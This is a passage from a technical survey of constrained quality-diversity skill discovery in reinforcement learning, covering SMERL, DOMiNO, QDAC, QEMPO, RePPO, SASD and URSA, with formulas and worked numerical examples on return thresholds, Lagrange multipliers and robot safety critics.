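With the estimate at 700, a skill can sit 29% below the true best and still meet a nominal margin of 10%. The diversity reward pushes skills towards the threshold, so some will probably end up there. If the estimate is instead more than about 11% too high (a factor of 1/0.9), the threshold lies above anything the agent can achieve on average. Only lucky episodes then earn the diversity reward, and the skills remain near-copies of one ordinary solution.

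Overestimating the reference return is safer than underestimating it. An overestimate wastes training time, but the designer notices it because the skills look alike. An underestimate is harder to detect because every skill passes. Recording the share of episodes in which each skill opens the gate helps detect both errors. A share near zero late in training suggests that the reference is too high, and a share near one in the first few thousand steps suggests that it is too low.

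### One episode or an average

SMERL compares the return of a single episode with the threshold, whereas DOMiNO compares two running averages. Averaging over episodes makes the check more reliable. With the threshold at 801 and the same standard deviation of 30, a skill that averages 780 passes 24% of single-episode checks but would pass only about 1% of checks that used a ten-episode average. A skill that averages 820 fails 26% of single-episode checks but would fail only 2% of ten-episode checks.

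However, an average can hide a rare accident. Nine episodes at 880 and one fall at 150 average 807, which is above the threshold, so a gate on the average would give the diversity reward even for the fall. A gate on single episodes would withhold the reward only for the fall. A designer concerned about falls can require both the recent average and the current episode to pass.

Neither check guarantees that the finished skills meet the margin. In one training run that Kumar and colleagues report, the five Walker skills had returns of 894.2, 854.6, 793.8, 853.5 and 856.3 without disturbances. With R* at 890, the third skill falls about 7 points short of the threshold.

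### Choosing the margin

A designer can state the margin as an amount ε or as a ratio α. For a positive reference the two are interchangeable, with ε = (1 − α) R*, so a margin of 0.1 R* corresponds to α = 0.9. An amount makes sense when the designer knows what a point of reward represents, for example that a stumble lowers the return by about 20 points. A ratio is easier to reuse across tasks whose rewards have different scales.

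However, the ratio depends on where the reward's zero is set. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of a 200-step walking task raises every return by 200. This doesn't change the ranking of the policies if all episodes have the same length, but it raises a 10% margin from 89 points to 109.

Kumar and colleagues chose ε and the diversity weight in the same HalfCheetah search, trying ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 times the SAC return and four values of the weight. If they ran every combination, the search took 12 training runs, or about 18 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the reference agent. They chose 0.1, the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might have done better. They used 0.05 for their flat-arena navigation task.

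In a further analysis, they found that robustness depended on the margin, more strongly with obstacles than with forces, and that 0.1 again gave the best results. That analysis also used one training run per setting, and it fixed the diversity weight at 1 instead of the 10 used in the main experiments. The results are therefore better evidence for searching for a margin on each new task than for using 0.1 as a default. They judged margins by the return when an obstacle blocks the way, but a designer who wants safe skills should compare how often each candidate margin leads to unsafe behaviour.

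A wider margin usually allows more variety, but Zahavy and colleagues found that lowering α on a walking task did not always produce more diverse policies. They suggest that the skills settle near the minimum return allowed, so an α of 0.5 leads to "half walking", which may be less stable and have fewer distinct forms than proper walking. In such a case, widening the margin lowers the quality of the skills without making them more diverse.

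The margin also has little effect if the diversity weight is wrong. Zahavy and colleagues combined SMERL's gate with their own diversity reward and tuned the weight for ten policies. When they changed the number of policies, the same weight produced no diversity at any margin they tried.

### Negative returns

Kumar and colleagues chose their margin on HalfCheetah, where the reward is minus the distance to the goal, so all returns are negative and better policies have returns closer to zero. The printed formula, with ε = 0.1 R*, therefore puts the threshold above the reference return instead of below it. If R* is −75, ε is −7.5 and the threshold, R* − ε, is −67.5. Increasing the margin to 0.3 makes the threshold even stricter, at −52.5. DOMiNO's ratio has the same problem, since 0.9 × −75 is also −67.5.

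Using the absolute value of R* restores the intended direction. The table applies several rules to the returns that Kumar and colleagues published for five HalfCheetah skills: −86.3, −87.2, −133.1, −77.0 and −72.3. The reference return of −75 is illustrative.

| Margin | Threshold | Skills that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × R*, sign included | −67.5 | None |
| 0.1 × absolute value of R* | −82.5 | Two: −77.0 and −72.3 |
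| 0.2 × absolute value of R* | −90 | Four: all except −133.1 |
| 0.3 × absolute value of R* | −97.5 | Four: all except −133.1 |
| 0.1 × improvement over standing still | −217.5 | All five |

When the best possible return is near zero, the margin shrinks as the reference agent improves, even with the absolute value. A reference return of −40 would give a margin of only 4 points, although each point still represents the same distance.

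The last row avoids this by setting the margin as a fraction of the reference's improvement over a baseline. A cheetah that stands still 3 units from the goal for 500 steps has a return of −1,500. The reference improves on that by 1,425, so a margin of a tenth is 142.5. This rule gives the same result if the designer adds a constant to every reward or multiplies all rewards by a positive number. Here a tenth is too lenient, because it admits the skill with a return of −133.1. A margin of 2% would put the threshold at −103.5 and exclude that skill.

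A moving reference can temporarily cause the sign problem even if the finished agent has positive returns. If a penalty for falling keeps the reference policy's return at −100 early in training, a ratio of 0.9 requires every other skill to reach −90, which is better than the reference itself. Setting the margin as a fixed amount below the reference return avoids this.

### When there is no task reward

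Pure skill discovery has no task return, so a reference cannot be estimated. The simplest remedy is to add a modest task reward. Zahavy and colleagues rewarded a simulated walker for standing, and their ten policies variously stood on both legs, stood on either leg, spread the legs, or stamped. For a reward this simple, the designer may be able to calculate the maximum return. If a robot earns 1 per step while upright and 0 after falling, the maximum over 1,000 steps is 1,000. *DiscoDemo*'s gate similarly needed no reference, because an episode either completes the task or does not.

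*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) requires a task reward but no estimate of the best return, because it swaps the objective and the constraint. Here z lists target values for chosen features, such as the robot's velocity or the share of time each foot touches the ground. The agent maximises its task return while keeping its average features within a set distance of z.

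This method also drops the minimum standard. Grillotti and colleagues' four-legged robot is rewarded for moving forward but has to learn velocities from −5 to 5 metres per second, so it also learns backward skills, however little reward they earn. The designer has to exclude unwanted behaviour by choosing the features and the range of z.

### A trained language model as the quality floor

Developers of language models often already have a trained model that can serve as the reference. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, use one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF raises the score that a reward model gives to the responses, with a penalty for departing from the original model. Their method, QEMPO, seeks the policy whose responses have the highest entropy, meaning that they are as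 evenly spread as possible, without scoring lower on average than the RLHF model:

maximise H(π) subject to E[r(x,y)] ≥ R

Here r(x,y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and R is the RLHF model's expected reward. This corresponds to a frozen reference with a margin of zero. There is still room for variety because the RLHF model inherits the original model's tendency to favour some equally good responses over others.

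Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B, each with a reward of 1, and a bad one with a reward of 0. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. RLHF might change these to about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, for an expected reward of 0.99. A policy that gives A and B probabilities of 0.495 each and the bad response 0.01 has the same expected reward and much more variety.

Pan and colleagues show that the solution has the form π(y|x) = exp(λ r(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier λ has to be large enough for the expected reward to reach R. But in their experiments they set λ by hand instead of adjusting it until the model's expected reward reached R, so training did not enforce the constraint.

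On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions scored by another language model, QEMPO matched or slightly exceeded RLHF on all four models tested and gave more varied responses. A version that also limits departure from the original model scored below RLHF on both Llama models (5.55 against 5.68 on the smaller, 7.31 against 7.80 on the larger). MT-Bench measures the quality that the floor is meant to protect, although its score is not the reward used in the constraint.

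When Pan and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with newly generated responses, the entropy term also encouraged variety among wrong answers, and the reward fell sharply. They fixed this with a form of gating, applying the term only to correct responses. Their simplified published code is stricter and applies it only if every response to a problem is correct. With the restriction, single-attempt accuracy stayed close to RLHF's, and the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts was higher, especially on harder problems.

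## Adjusting the balance automatically with Lagrange multipliers

DOMiNO removes the separate diversity weight that SMERL's gate needs. Zahavy and colleagues give each skill its own Lagrange multiplier, which shifts the reward towards the task while the skill is below its threshold and towards diversity while it is above. The problem to be solved is

maximise Diversity(π_1, …, π_n) subject to v_i ≥ α v* for every i

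Here π_i is the shared network run with the i-th value of z, v_i is that skill's average task reward per step, and v* is the same average for the reference policy. The required fraction α is 0.9 in most experiments.

### Diversity as distance between average behaviours

DOMiNO describes each step by a list of measurements φ(s,a), called features, and has no discriminator. For a simulated walker, the features are the positions and velocities of its joints. They come straight from the simulator, whereas METRA's φ is a learned map. Zahavy and colleagues also tried learned features. The expected features ψ_i are the average of φ over the states and actions that skill i visits.

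Two skills count as different if their expected features are far apart. The diversity of a set is half the sum, over all skills, of the squared distance to the nearest other skill:

Diversity = 0.5 · Σ_i min_{j≠i} ‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖²

Using the nearest neighbour prevents one eccentric skill from making up for nine identical ones. To turn this score into a reward, Zahavy and colleagues differentiate it. If j is the skill nearest to i, the derivative of 0.5‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² with respect to ψ_i is ψ_i − ψ_j. Visiting a state more often moves ψ_i in the direction of that state's features, so the visit is worth

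r_div = φ(s,a)·(ψ_i − ψ_j)

Suppose the features record whether the left and right feet touch the ground. Skill i has expected features (0.8, 0.3), and its nearest neighbour has (0.4, 0.5), so the difference is (0.4, −0.2). The reward at each time step is 0.4 when only the left foot is down, 0.2 when both feet are down, and −0.2 when only the right foot is down. The skill therefore learns to favour the left foot even more.

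Averages don't capture the order of events. A robot that hops quickly from foot to foot has the same expected foot contacts as one that stands on its left foot for half the episode and its right foot for the other half. Like DIAYN's reward, this one also doesn't account for danger. Lying on the ground changes the average joint positions a lot, so only the constraint on task reward discourages it.

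### Stopping at a chosen distance

With this reward, skills are never different enough. The diversity reward even grows as they separate, because doubling the distance doubles the vector ψ_i − ψ_j. Zahavy and colleagues' alternative objective adds an attraction that takes over beyond a chosen distance ℓ0. They modelled it on the Van der Waals forces between atoms:

maximise Σ_i (0.5 ℓ_i² − 0.2 ℓ_i⁵/ℓ0³)

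Here ℓ_i is the distance from skill i to its nearest neighbour. The derivative of each term is ℓ_i − ℓ_i⁴/ℓ0³, or ℓ_i(1 − (ℓ_i/ℓ0)³), which gives the reward

r_div = (1 − (ℓ_i/ℓ0)³) · φ(s,a)·(ψ_i − ψ_j)

The table shows the result for ℓ0 = 1. The net push is the factor times the distance, because the vector ψ_i − ψ_j has length ℓ_i.

| Distance to nearest skill | Factor 1 − (ℓ/ℓ0)³ | Net push | Effect |
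|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.44 | Drives the skills apart |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1.5 | −2.375 | −3.56 | Pulls the skills together |

The diversity reward is zero at the target distance, leaving only the task reward. Beyond that distance it pulls skills back together, and the pull at 1.5 times the target is about eight times as strong as the push apart at half the target. This suits a designer who worries about extreme postures, because a skill gains nothing by exaggerating a difference that is already large enough.

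In tests with the simulated walker, ℓ0 controlled the distance between skills and α controlled their task reward, largely independently. Zahavy and colleagues also tried adding the distance-targeting reward directly to the task reward, without a multiplier. The skills still settled near the chosen distance, but when both the number of skills and the distance were large, they performed worse on the task.

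### How the multiplier moves

Skill i trains on a weighted average of the two rewards:

r = σ(μ_i) · r_task + (1 − σ(μ_i)) · r_div

The function σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)) turns any number μ into a task weight between 0 and 1, and the diversity weight is 1 − σ(μ). The ratio of the task weight to the diversity weight is e^μ, which corresponds to the ordinary Lagrange multiplier λ, so a task weight of 0.75 is equivalent to λ = 3. An unbounded λ could make the rewards large enough to destabilise training, whereas the weighted average keeps them on a steady scale.

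Training adjusts μ_i by gradient steps:

μ_i ← μ_i + η · σ(μ_i)(1 − σ(μ_i)) · (α v* − v_i)

The last bracket is the skill's shortfall, and η is a learning rate. Suppose the reference policy earns 1 per step and α is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.9. The skill starts with μ = 0, which weights the two rewards equally, and we set η to 10 to make the changes visible. The average rewards in the first column are illustrative.

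| Skill's average task reward | Shortfall | Change in μ | New weight on task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | +0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 | +0.04 | 0.75 |
| 0.96 | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| 0.94 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.72 |

In the first row, the change is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. The task weight keeps falling while the skill's task reward is above the threshold, which is why DOMiNO's skills tend to finish close to the threshold.

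The real updates are much smaller. Zahavy and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, with a learning rate of 0.001. While the shortfall keeps the same sign, μ moves by roughly 0.001 per update, however large the shortfall is. Raising the task weight from 0.50 to 0.73 therefore takes about 1,000 updates. If a skill suddenly starts falling over, its reward will stay weighted towards diversity for some time. A designer who needs a faster response can raise the learning rate, but the weight may then swing back and forth.

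DOMiNO's failure mode is fairly safe. If a skill cannot reach the threshold, its task weight approaches 1 and it becomes an ordinary task policy.

### Why a fixed weight cannot replace the multiplier

Running DOMiNO once and then reusing the final weights as constants does not work in general. Zahavy and colleagues call this mistake the "scalarization fallacy", a term they take from Csaba Szepesvári.

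Suppose a skill can divide its time between standing, which earns a task reward of 1 and no diversity reward, and crouching, which earns a diversity reward of 1 and no task reward. With a task-reward threshold of 0.9, the best solution is to stand 90% of the time and crouch for the rest. If the task weight is instead fixed at c and the diversity weight at 1 − c, the skill does best by standing all the time when c is above 0.5 and by crouching all the time when c is below 0.5. At 0.5, every division of time earns the same total, so no constant weight singles out the 90% solution.

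Adjusting the multiplier during training can keep the skill near the 90% threshold. When the agent stands too little, the weight rises above 0.5 and makes standing more rewarding. When it stands more than required, the weight drops below 0.5. However, the skill may hover around the threshold instead of settling on it, so the last update may leave it below the threshold.

The right weight also changes during training. The repulsive reward grows as skills move apart, so under a fixed weight, a skill that has begun to drift from its neighbour is pushed away more strongly. Each skill has a different neighbour, so it may need a different weight.

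### The comparison on the standing task

Zahavy and colleagues compared four ways of combining the rewards on walker.stand, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot must stay upright. All four used the repulsive diversity reward and ten policies. One of them, reverse SMERL, applies SMERL's gate to the task reward instead of the diversity reward, so the task reward switches off once the skill meets the threshold and the diversity reward stays on throughout.

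| Method | Reward below the threshold | Reward at or above it | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | c · r_task + (1 − c) · r_div | The same | c |
| SMERL | r_task | r_task + c_d · r_div | α and c_d |
| Reverse SMERL | r_task + c_d · r_div | c_d · r_div | α and c_d |
| DOMiNO | Weighted average, task weight rising | Weighted average, task weight falling | α |

They plotted the task return of each set of skills against its diversity, over five training runs per setting. Fixed weights produced either diverse skills that ignored the task or good skills that were all alike, with little in between, much as the standing-and-crouching example would suggest. DOMiNO's sets lay along the outer edge of the plot, with the highest diversity for a given return, and moved smoothly along it as α changed. SMERL reached the same edge when its diversity weight was well chosen, but otherwise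 often fell short. Reverse SMERL also performed much like DOMiNO when properly tuned.

For a given α, DOMiNO kept roughly the same task reward at every set size tested. Larger sets were less diverse by the nearest-neighbour measure, as expected when more skills share the same space.

These results mainly support using the multiplier to reduce tuning. They do not compare DOMiNO with SMERL as Kumar and colleagues published it, since that version uses DIAYN's reward. Zahavy and colleagues also say they do not claim to outperform earlier methods.

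### Adapting to a changed robot

The adaptation test checked whether the diverse skills were useful. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten policies on the ordinary standing and walking tasks, then altered the simulator in five ways. Four changed the robot's body or physics, and the fifth repeatedly switched off two joints. In each altered environment, they ran every policy for 10 trial episodes and evaluated the best one for 40 more. They repeated this over 20 training runs and divided each result by the return of a single policy trained only on the task.

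DOMiNO matched this baseline under small alterations and earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much return under large ones. Its return still fell as the alterations grew, but more slowly than the baseline's. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did about as well as one, because all ten had learned the same behaviour. The gain therefore came from the differences between the skills rather than from having ten attempts.

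DOMiNO also beat SMERL in the main comparison, but the choice of SMERL's diversity weight explains much of the gap. Zahavy and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 based on results from the unaltered standing task. When they tried other values, SMERL with a weight of 1 adapted about as well as DOMiNO. A designer who could not see the altered environments in advance would have had no reason to choose that weight.

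Selecting a policy this way takes 100 trial episodes, although about 30 were enough to beat the baseline.

### Local optima and missing guarantees

DOMiNO borrows its training procedure from problems of minimising a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region. The procedure is proven to converge on those problems, although the proof concerns the average of all the policies produced during training, not the last one. Maximising the distance between skills is a different problem because it means climbing the sides of the bowl, which may have several separate high points.

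Suppose a feature can range from 0 to 1, the neighbouring skill sits at 0.4, and the new skill starts at 0.3. The difference ψ_i − ψ_j is −0.1, so the reward pushes the new skill down towards 0, where the distance is 0.4. Because it started below its neighbour, it misses the larger distance of 0.6 that it would have reached at 1. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, had already proved that DIAYN's objective has the same shape when skills are compared by the states they visit in the long run. They noted that random starting points and noisy updates may lessen the problem in practice.

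That earlier work solved the same constrained problem one policy at a time. The first policy learned the task and set the reference value, and each later policy maximised its difference from those already in the set. Each new policy required a complete training run, whereas DOMiNO trains all the policies together. Each policy's reward therefore shifts constantly, because it depends on where the others are.

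Zahavy and colleagues did not prove that DOMiNO converges when it updates the policies, the diversity reward and the multipliers simultaneously. They state that the constrained formulation guarantees near-optimal policies, but this holds only if the problem is solved exactly. The evidence that training gets close to an exact solution is experimental, mostly from simulated walkers.

### Adaptive weights with other constraints

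The same mechanism can enforce a different constraint. Grillotti and colleagues use it in Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic (QDAC) to keep each skill's average features within a distance δ of its target z. A neural network outputs a weight λ(s,z) between 0 and 1 for each state and target, and the policy maximises

(1 − λ(s,z)) · V(s,z) − λ(s,z) · ‖(1 − γ)ψ(s,z) − z‖

V(s,z) is the predicted task return from state s, and ψ(s,z) is the predicted discounted sum of future features. Multiplying this sum by 1 − γ turns it into an average. The network for λ trains like a classifier, with label 1 where the predicted distance exceeds δ and 0 elsewhere. The robot can therefore prioritize its target in states where it is off course and the task elsewhere.

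Comparing the features with the target at each step, instead of comparing their average, can favour skills that miss the target. Suppose the target is for a foot to touch the ground 60% of the time. At each step, the distance from the target is 0.4 if the foot is down and 0.6 if it is up. A per-step penalty therefore averages 0.48 for a robot that hits the target exactly, but only 0.4 for one that never lifts the foot. When Grillotti and colleagues tried the per-step version, the robots learned only skills in which each foot was always or never on the ground.

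Grillotti and colleagues tested QDAC on six locomotion tasks with ten training runs each and reported 15% more diverse behaviours and 38% higher performance than the other methods. The most useful comparison for judging the multipliers is with a version that kept λ fixed. That version earned similar returns on the skills it could perform, but it covered a smaller range of skills and did worse on a jumping task that needed a strong weight on the target. They compared QDAC with DOMiNO only on adaptation, where DOMiNO coped slightly better with altered gravity and QDAC did better at getting around a wall.

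QDAC fails in the opposite direction from DOMiNO. If a target is out of reach, λ approaches 1 and the task return, including any penalty for falling that the designer put into it, loses its influence. URSA, the method for physical robots in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, builds on QDAC.

*Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a Lagrangian-based method to adapt the weight on the intrinsic reward when an agent has one task to learn and needs no separate skills. The intrinsic reward helps the agent explore, but it can keep distracting the agent after it has found the task reward. Adapting the weight reduced this distraction and raised the average task reward on several simulated robots.

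They also propose a skill-discovery method that uses no task reward, and compare it with fifteen others. It needed 20 million steps on the simulated ant, while LSD needed 400 million. However, its constraint applies to the network that encodes states, so, like METRA's, it makes learning more efficient but doesn't rule out any behaviour of the robot.

### When the skills cannot reach the alternatives

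A multiplier can only balance behaviours that the agent has found. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) found that DOMiNO often fails to find alternative solutions when a robot arm has to handle objects. In their button-pressing task, all the skills from one training run often pressed the button with the same part of the arm. In a maze, most skills took the safe route around the obstacles. Collisions separated the solutions and lowered the task reward, so small changes to a policy could not lead from one solution to another.

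To fix this, they search for whole movements before training any policy. Each candidate is a smooth curve defined by a few control points. An evolutionary algorithm varies the curves, runs them in the simulator and searches for a diverse set, using DOMiNO's threshold and one multiplier per curve. The curves are fixed sequences of commands that cannot react to a disturbance, so the next stage uses DOMiNO's rewards to train policies that can. Half of each training batch comes from the best quarter of the recorded movements, which keeps the policies from forgetting them.

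Across four tasks with five runs each, this produced 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest competing method, with a similar task return and the same total number of simulator steps. The diversity reward was still necessary, because the skills became alike again when Braun and colleagues trained policies on the recorded movements without it.

In one test that bears directly on safety, they raised the collision penalty in the button task far above its usual level, as a cautious designer might. DOMiNO's policies then avoided contact, never pressed the button and had returns near zero. A return threshold doesn't prevent this, because if the reference policy's return is zero, 90% of it is also zero, and a skill that stays still meets the constraint. When the policies started from the recorded movements, they all pressed the button, although their returns also fell.

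### Diversity without a return floor

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop both the threshold and the multiplier. Their method, RePPO, trains a set of separate policies to maximise

Σ_n f_n − Σ_{i<j} √(f_i f_j) · exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖²/ℓ²)

Here f_n is the return of policy n, b_n describes its behaviour, such as the share of time each foot is on the ground, and ℓ is now a fixed scale for how far the repulsion reaches. The second sum penalises overlap. Two policies with returns of 100 together score 200 if they behave very differently, but only 100 if they behave identically. The penalty also depends on the returns, so a policy with a return near zero is hardly repelled.

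The derivative of this objective assigns each policy an exact weight on its task reward:

W_k = 1 − 0.5 · Σ_{i≠k} √(f_i/f_k) · exp(−‖b_k − b_i‖²/ℓ²)

If all 32 policies are equally good and behave identically, which is quite likely early in training, W is 1 − 31/2 = −14.5. A negative weight rewards the robot for doing the task badly. Hedayatian and colleagues tried the exact weight on a simulated humanoid, and training collapsed in all three runs. The best policy had a return of 282, compared with 8,336 for the standard version, which fixes the weight at 1 and caps the diversity term. This failure cannot occur in DOMiNO, because its task weight always stays between 0 and 1.

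The cap partly replaces a multiplier, but the designer has to set its value by hand. On the humanoid, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the effective number of distinct behaviours from 3.9 to 6.3 with little change in the average return. Raising it further to 8 added almost no diversity and cut the average return by about a quarter.

RePPO scored higher on a combined measure of quality and diversity than four evolutionary methods and a set of independently trained policies on all four locomotion tasks. The comparison did not include DOMiNO. RePPO also worked on games played from screen images and on language models. Five versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned distinct styles of writing mathematical solutions. Their average accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 42.3% for independently trained versions.

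RePPO sets no minimum return for each policy, and many of its policies perform poorly. On HalfCheetah, its policies averaged 4,419, while independently trained ones averaged 9,125. A DOMiNO-style threshold at 90% of the latter would be about 8,200, far above the RePPO average. On the ant, only 12 of the 32 policies reached a quarter of the best return that any method found. Hedayatian and colleagues discarded the rest before measuring quality and diversity, but a robot learning on hardware would already have run them.

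## Keeping skills out of unsafe states with costs and safety critics

A return threshold requires a task reward, and a designer who wants a general repertoire of skills may not have one. The designer may still be able to list what the robot must avoid, such as pressing too hard or knocking an object off the table. The algorithm can check every state against this list, whichever skill is running.

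*Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), from the robotics laboratory NAVER LABS, presents SASD, a method built on this idea. SASD trains skills that a later controller can chain together to do a task without considering safety again.

### The safety critic

The designer first writes an indicator u(s), which is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The indicator alone comes too late, because it changes only when the robot is already in an unsafe state. SASD therefore trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted chance of reaching an unsafe state from here on. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value at one step to the value at the next:

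Q_safe(s,a) = u(s) + (1 − u(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q_safe(s′,a′)]

Here a′ is the action that the policy chooses in the next state s′, and γ_safe is a discount factor slightly below 1. In an unsafe state the value is 1. In a safe state it is γ_safe times the expected value at the next step. If γ_safe is 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 10 steps gives a value of 0.90, and one that is certain to happen in 100 steps gives 0.37. The value depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it would happen, so a 37% chance of a violation on the next step also gives about 0.37.

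Kim and colleagues train the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the right-hand side, which keeps the target steady. The recursion stops at the first unsafe state, so the critic doesn't distinguish a brief violation from a long one.

### The constrained objective

SASD's objective is

maximise I(S,S′;Z) subject to E[u(s)] < ε

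I(S,S′;Z) is the mutual information between the skill and a step from one state to the next, and ε is the tolerated level of danger, unrelated to SMERL's margin. Kim and colleagues use LSD's intrinsic reward, (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. Their φ receives only the position and orientation of the object on the table, so the skills differ in how they move the object.

In training, the safety critic takes the place of the indicator, and the policy maximises

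E[ Q_skill(s,a,z) − λ · (Q_safe(s,a) − ε) ]

where Q_skill is the predicted intrinsic return and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which responds to the critic's average value. DOMiNO has a multiplier for each skill, but SASD has a single λ for the whole repertoire, so cautious skills can make up for a dangerous one.

Replacing the indicator with the critic changes what ε limits. E[u(s)] is the share of time steps that the robot spends in unsafe states. One unsafe step in a 300-step episode is a share of only 0.3%, so a limit of 1% can be met even if every episode contains a violation. The critic is stricter because its value rises before the violation. If γ_safe is 0.99 and the only unsafe step is the last one, the critic averages about 0.32 over the episode, and a limit of 0.01 allows such a violation in about 3% of episodes. If the only unsafe step is the tenth, the average is about 0.03,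 and the same limit allows the violation in about 31% of episodes. Because ε does not determine the number of unsafe episodes, a designer has to count them directly.

### Training on sequences of skills

Skills that are safe one at a time can be unsafe in sequence. One skill may leave a box near the edge of a table, and the next may push it off because that skill was trained only with the box starting in the middle.

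To prevent this, Kim and colleagues train on random sequences of three skills. They draw a value of z, run it for 100 steps, then draw another without resetting the robot. The critic learns from every state in the sequence, including those just after a switch. Random sequences still don't reach every situation that a later controller might create by choosing skills for a purpose, but safety held up fairly well when Kim and colleagues changed the switching rate and the length of the run.

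### A two-armed robot and five safety limits

The experiment used a simulated version of AMBIDEX, a robot with two arms and 14 joints, at a table with a box on it. Kim and colleagues ran 16,000 copies of the scene in parallel and finished training within 12 hours on one graphics card. They treated a state as unsafe if it broke any of five limits:

- a joint position beyond 95% of its physical limit
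- a joint speed above 10 radians per second
- a contact force on the robot of 100 newtons or more
- a hand speed above 2 metres per second
- the box outside the robot's reach

Without the constraint, the skills kept pushing the box out of reach and exceeded the force limit, because LSD rewards moving the box as far as possible. With the constraint, the robot handled the box within reach and without excessive force. Lower values of ε gave a larger share of safe episodes. The final intrinsic reward showed no clear relation to that share, so safety did not visibly reduce diversity here. Kim and colleagues expect this not to hold for other robots, limits or diversity rewards.

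They then trained a controller to choose skills for three downstream tasks: turning the box to a target orientation, moving it to a target position, and doing both at once. They compared SASD's skills with unconstrained skills and with safe learning from scratch, which trained a task policy and a safety critic together without skills. The controller learned faster with unconstrained skills than the policy trained from scratch did, but almost none of its episodes were safe. With SASD's skills, the controller learned fastest and performed the tasks best and most safely.

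Kim and colleagues hypothesize that the constraint speeds up learning by shrinking the search, because a controller whose skills never throw the box away has fewer useless options to try. They note that earlier work on safety critics found the same effect.

The choice of limits may account for part of the gain. Keeping the box within reach helps with all three tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this limit relies on knowledge of the tasks and would be wrong for throwing. They report that limits suited to every downstream task can make learning more efficient, but they publish no comparison of skills trained with and without the box limit. SASD also has an advantage in the comparison with learning from scratch, because its skills were already pretrained.

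An earlier workshop version, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, called the method SGSD and claimed "safety guarantees". The abstract of the 2023 paper mentions only satisfying safety constraints, but its conclusion still states that the method guarantees high levels of safety while a controller learns a new task. The method cannot guarantee safety, because the critic may be wrong and the constraint applies to an average.

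### URSA: a cost critic held at or below zero

SASD ran only in simulation. URSA, the method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, learns on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, so a fall can cause damage. It extends QDAC, so it has a task reward for moving forward, and adds a separate safety constraint.

The designer writes a cost c(s) that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in all others. URSA then trains an ordinary cost critic, the kind that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes alongside the usual critic for reward. It predicts the discounted sum of all future costs, whereas SASD's safety critic stops at the first unsafe state. URSA requires that

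C(s,z) = E[ Σ γ^i · c(s_{t+i}) ] ≤ 0

for every skill z. This condition has a loophole. If safe states have negative costs, enough of them can offset an unsafe one and keep the sum below zero.

The appendix shows that one of URSA's two experiments leaves the loophole open. For forward walking, the cost is 0.7 − r_upr, where r_upr measures how upright the robot is. The paper does not state the range of r_upr, but if it is 1 for a robot standing upright and 0 for one lying down, the cost per step is −0.3 when standing and 0.7 when lying down. With URSA's discount factor of 0.995, a robot that falls over would still satisfy the condition if it got up within 71 steps, or about three and a half seconds at 20 steps per second, and then stayed upright. A robot that kept falling and getting up quickly could spend nearly 30% of its time lying down.

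The other experiment, in which the robot tracks target velocities, closes the loophole. Its cost is

c = Σ_j max(0.7 − r_j, 0)

where the r_j are posture scores for the torso, hips, upper legs and lower legs. A safe state costs exactly 0, so it cannot offset anything, and the condition holds only if the robot never enters an unsafe state. A designer who adopts URSA's constraint should use this form.

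The stricter cost creates a theoretical difficulty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimising with a Lagrange multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained problem if Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy stays strictly inside the limit. When costs cannot fall below 0 and the limit is 0, no such policy exists. Updates based on the true expected cost also never lower the multiplier, because that cost is never negative.

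In practice, URSA clips its multipliers to between 0 and 1 for stability and uses them as weights. The policy maximises

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) · V − λ₁(1 − λ₂) · (distance to target − δ) − λ₂ · C

V is the predicted task return, λ₁ enforces the target skill and λ₂ enforces safety. Networks compute both weights for each state and skill. When λ₂ reaches 1, the policy only reduces the cost, regardless of the task or the target skill. This fixes a weakness of QDAC, where an unreachable target could outweigh a penalty for falling.

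URSA also chooses its target skills from a store of 4,096 feature vectors, and adds a vector only if it comes from a safe state. This keeps fallen postures from becoming targets, although the robot may be unable to hold a posture it passed through safely. URSA trains the policy on trajectories from a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, so the policy can learn from predicted falls as well as real ones.

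### What URSA achieved on the real robot

The real A1 robot learned from five hours of its own data. Joints or whole legs were then disabled, and the robot had eight trials to find a skill that still worked. URSA had the highest return in three of five tests on the real robot and in five of nine in simulation. The comparison included DayDreamer, which learns a single way of walking with the same kind of world model, and DOMiNiC, a relative of DOMiNO with eight skills and a return threshold of 90%. In simulation, URSA's skills covered a range of average joint angles four times as wide as either method's, but DOMiNiC did better than URSA when entire legs failed.

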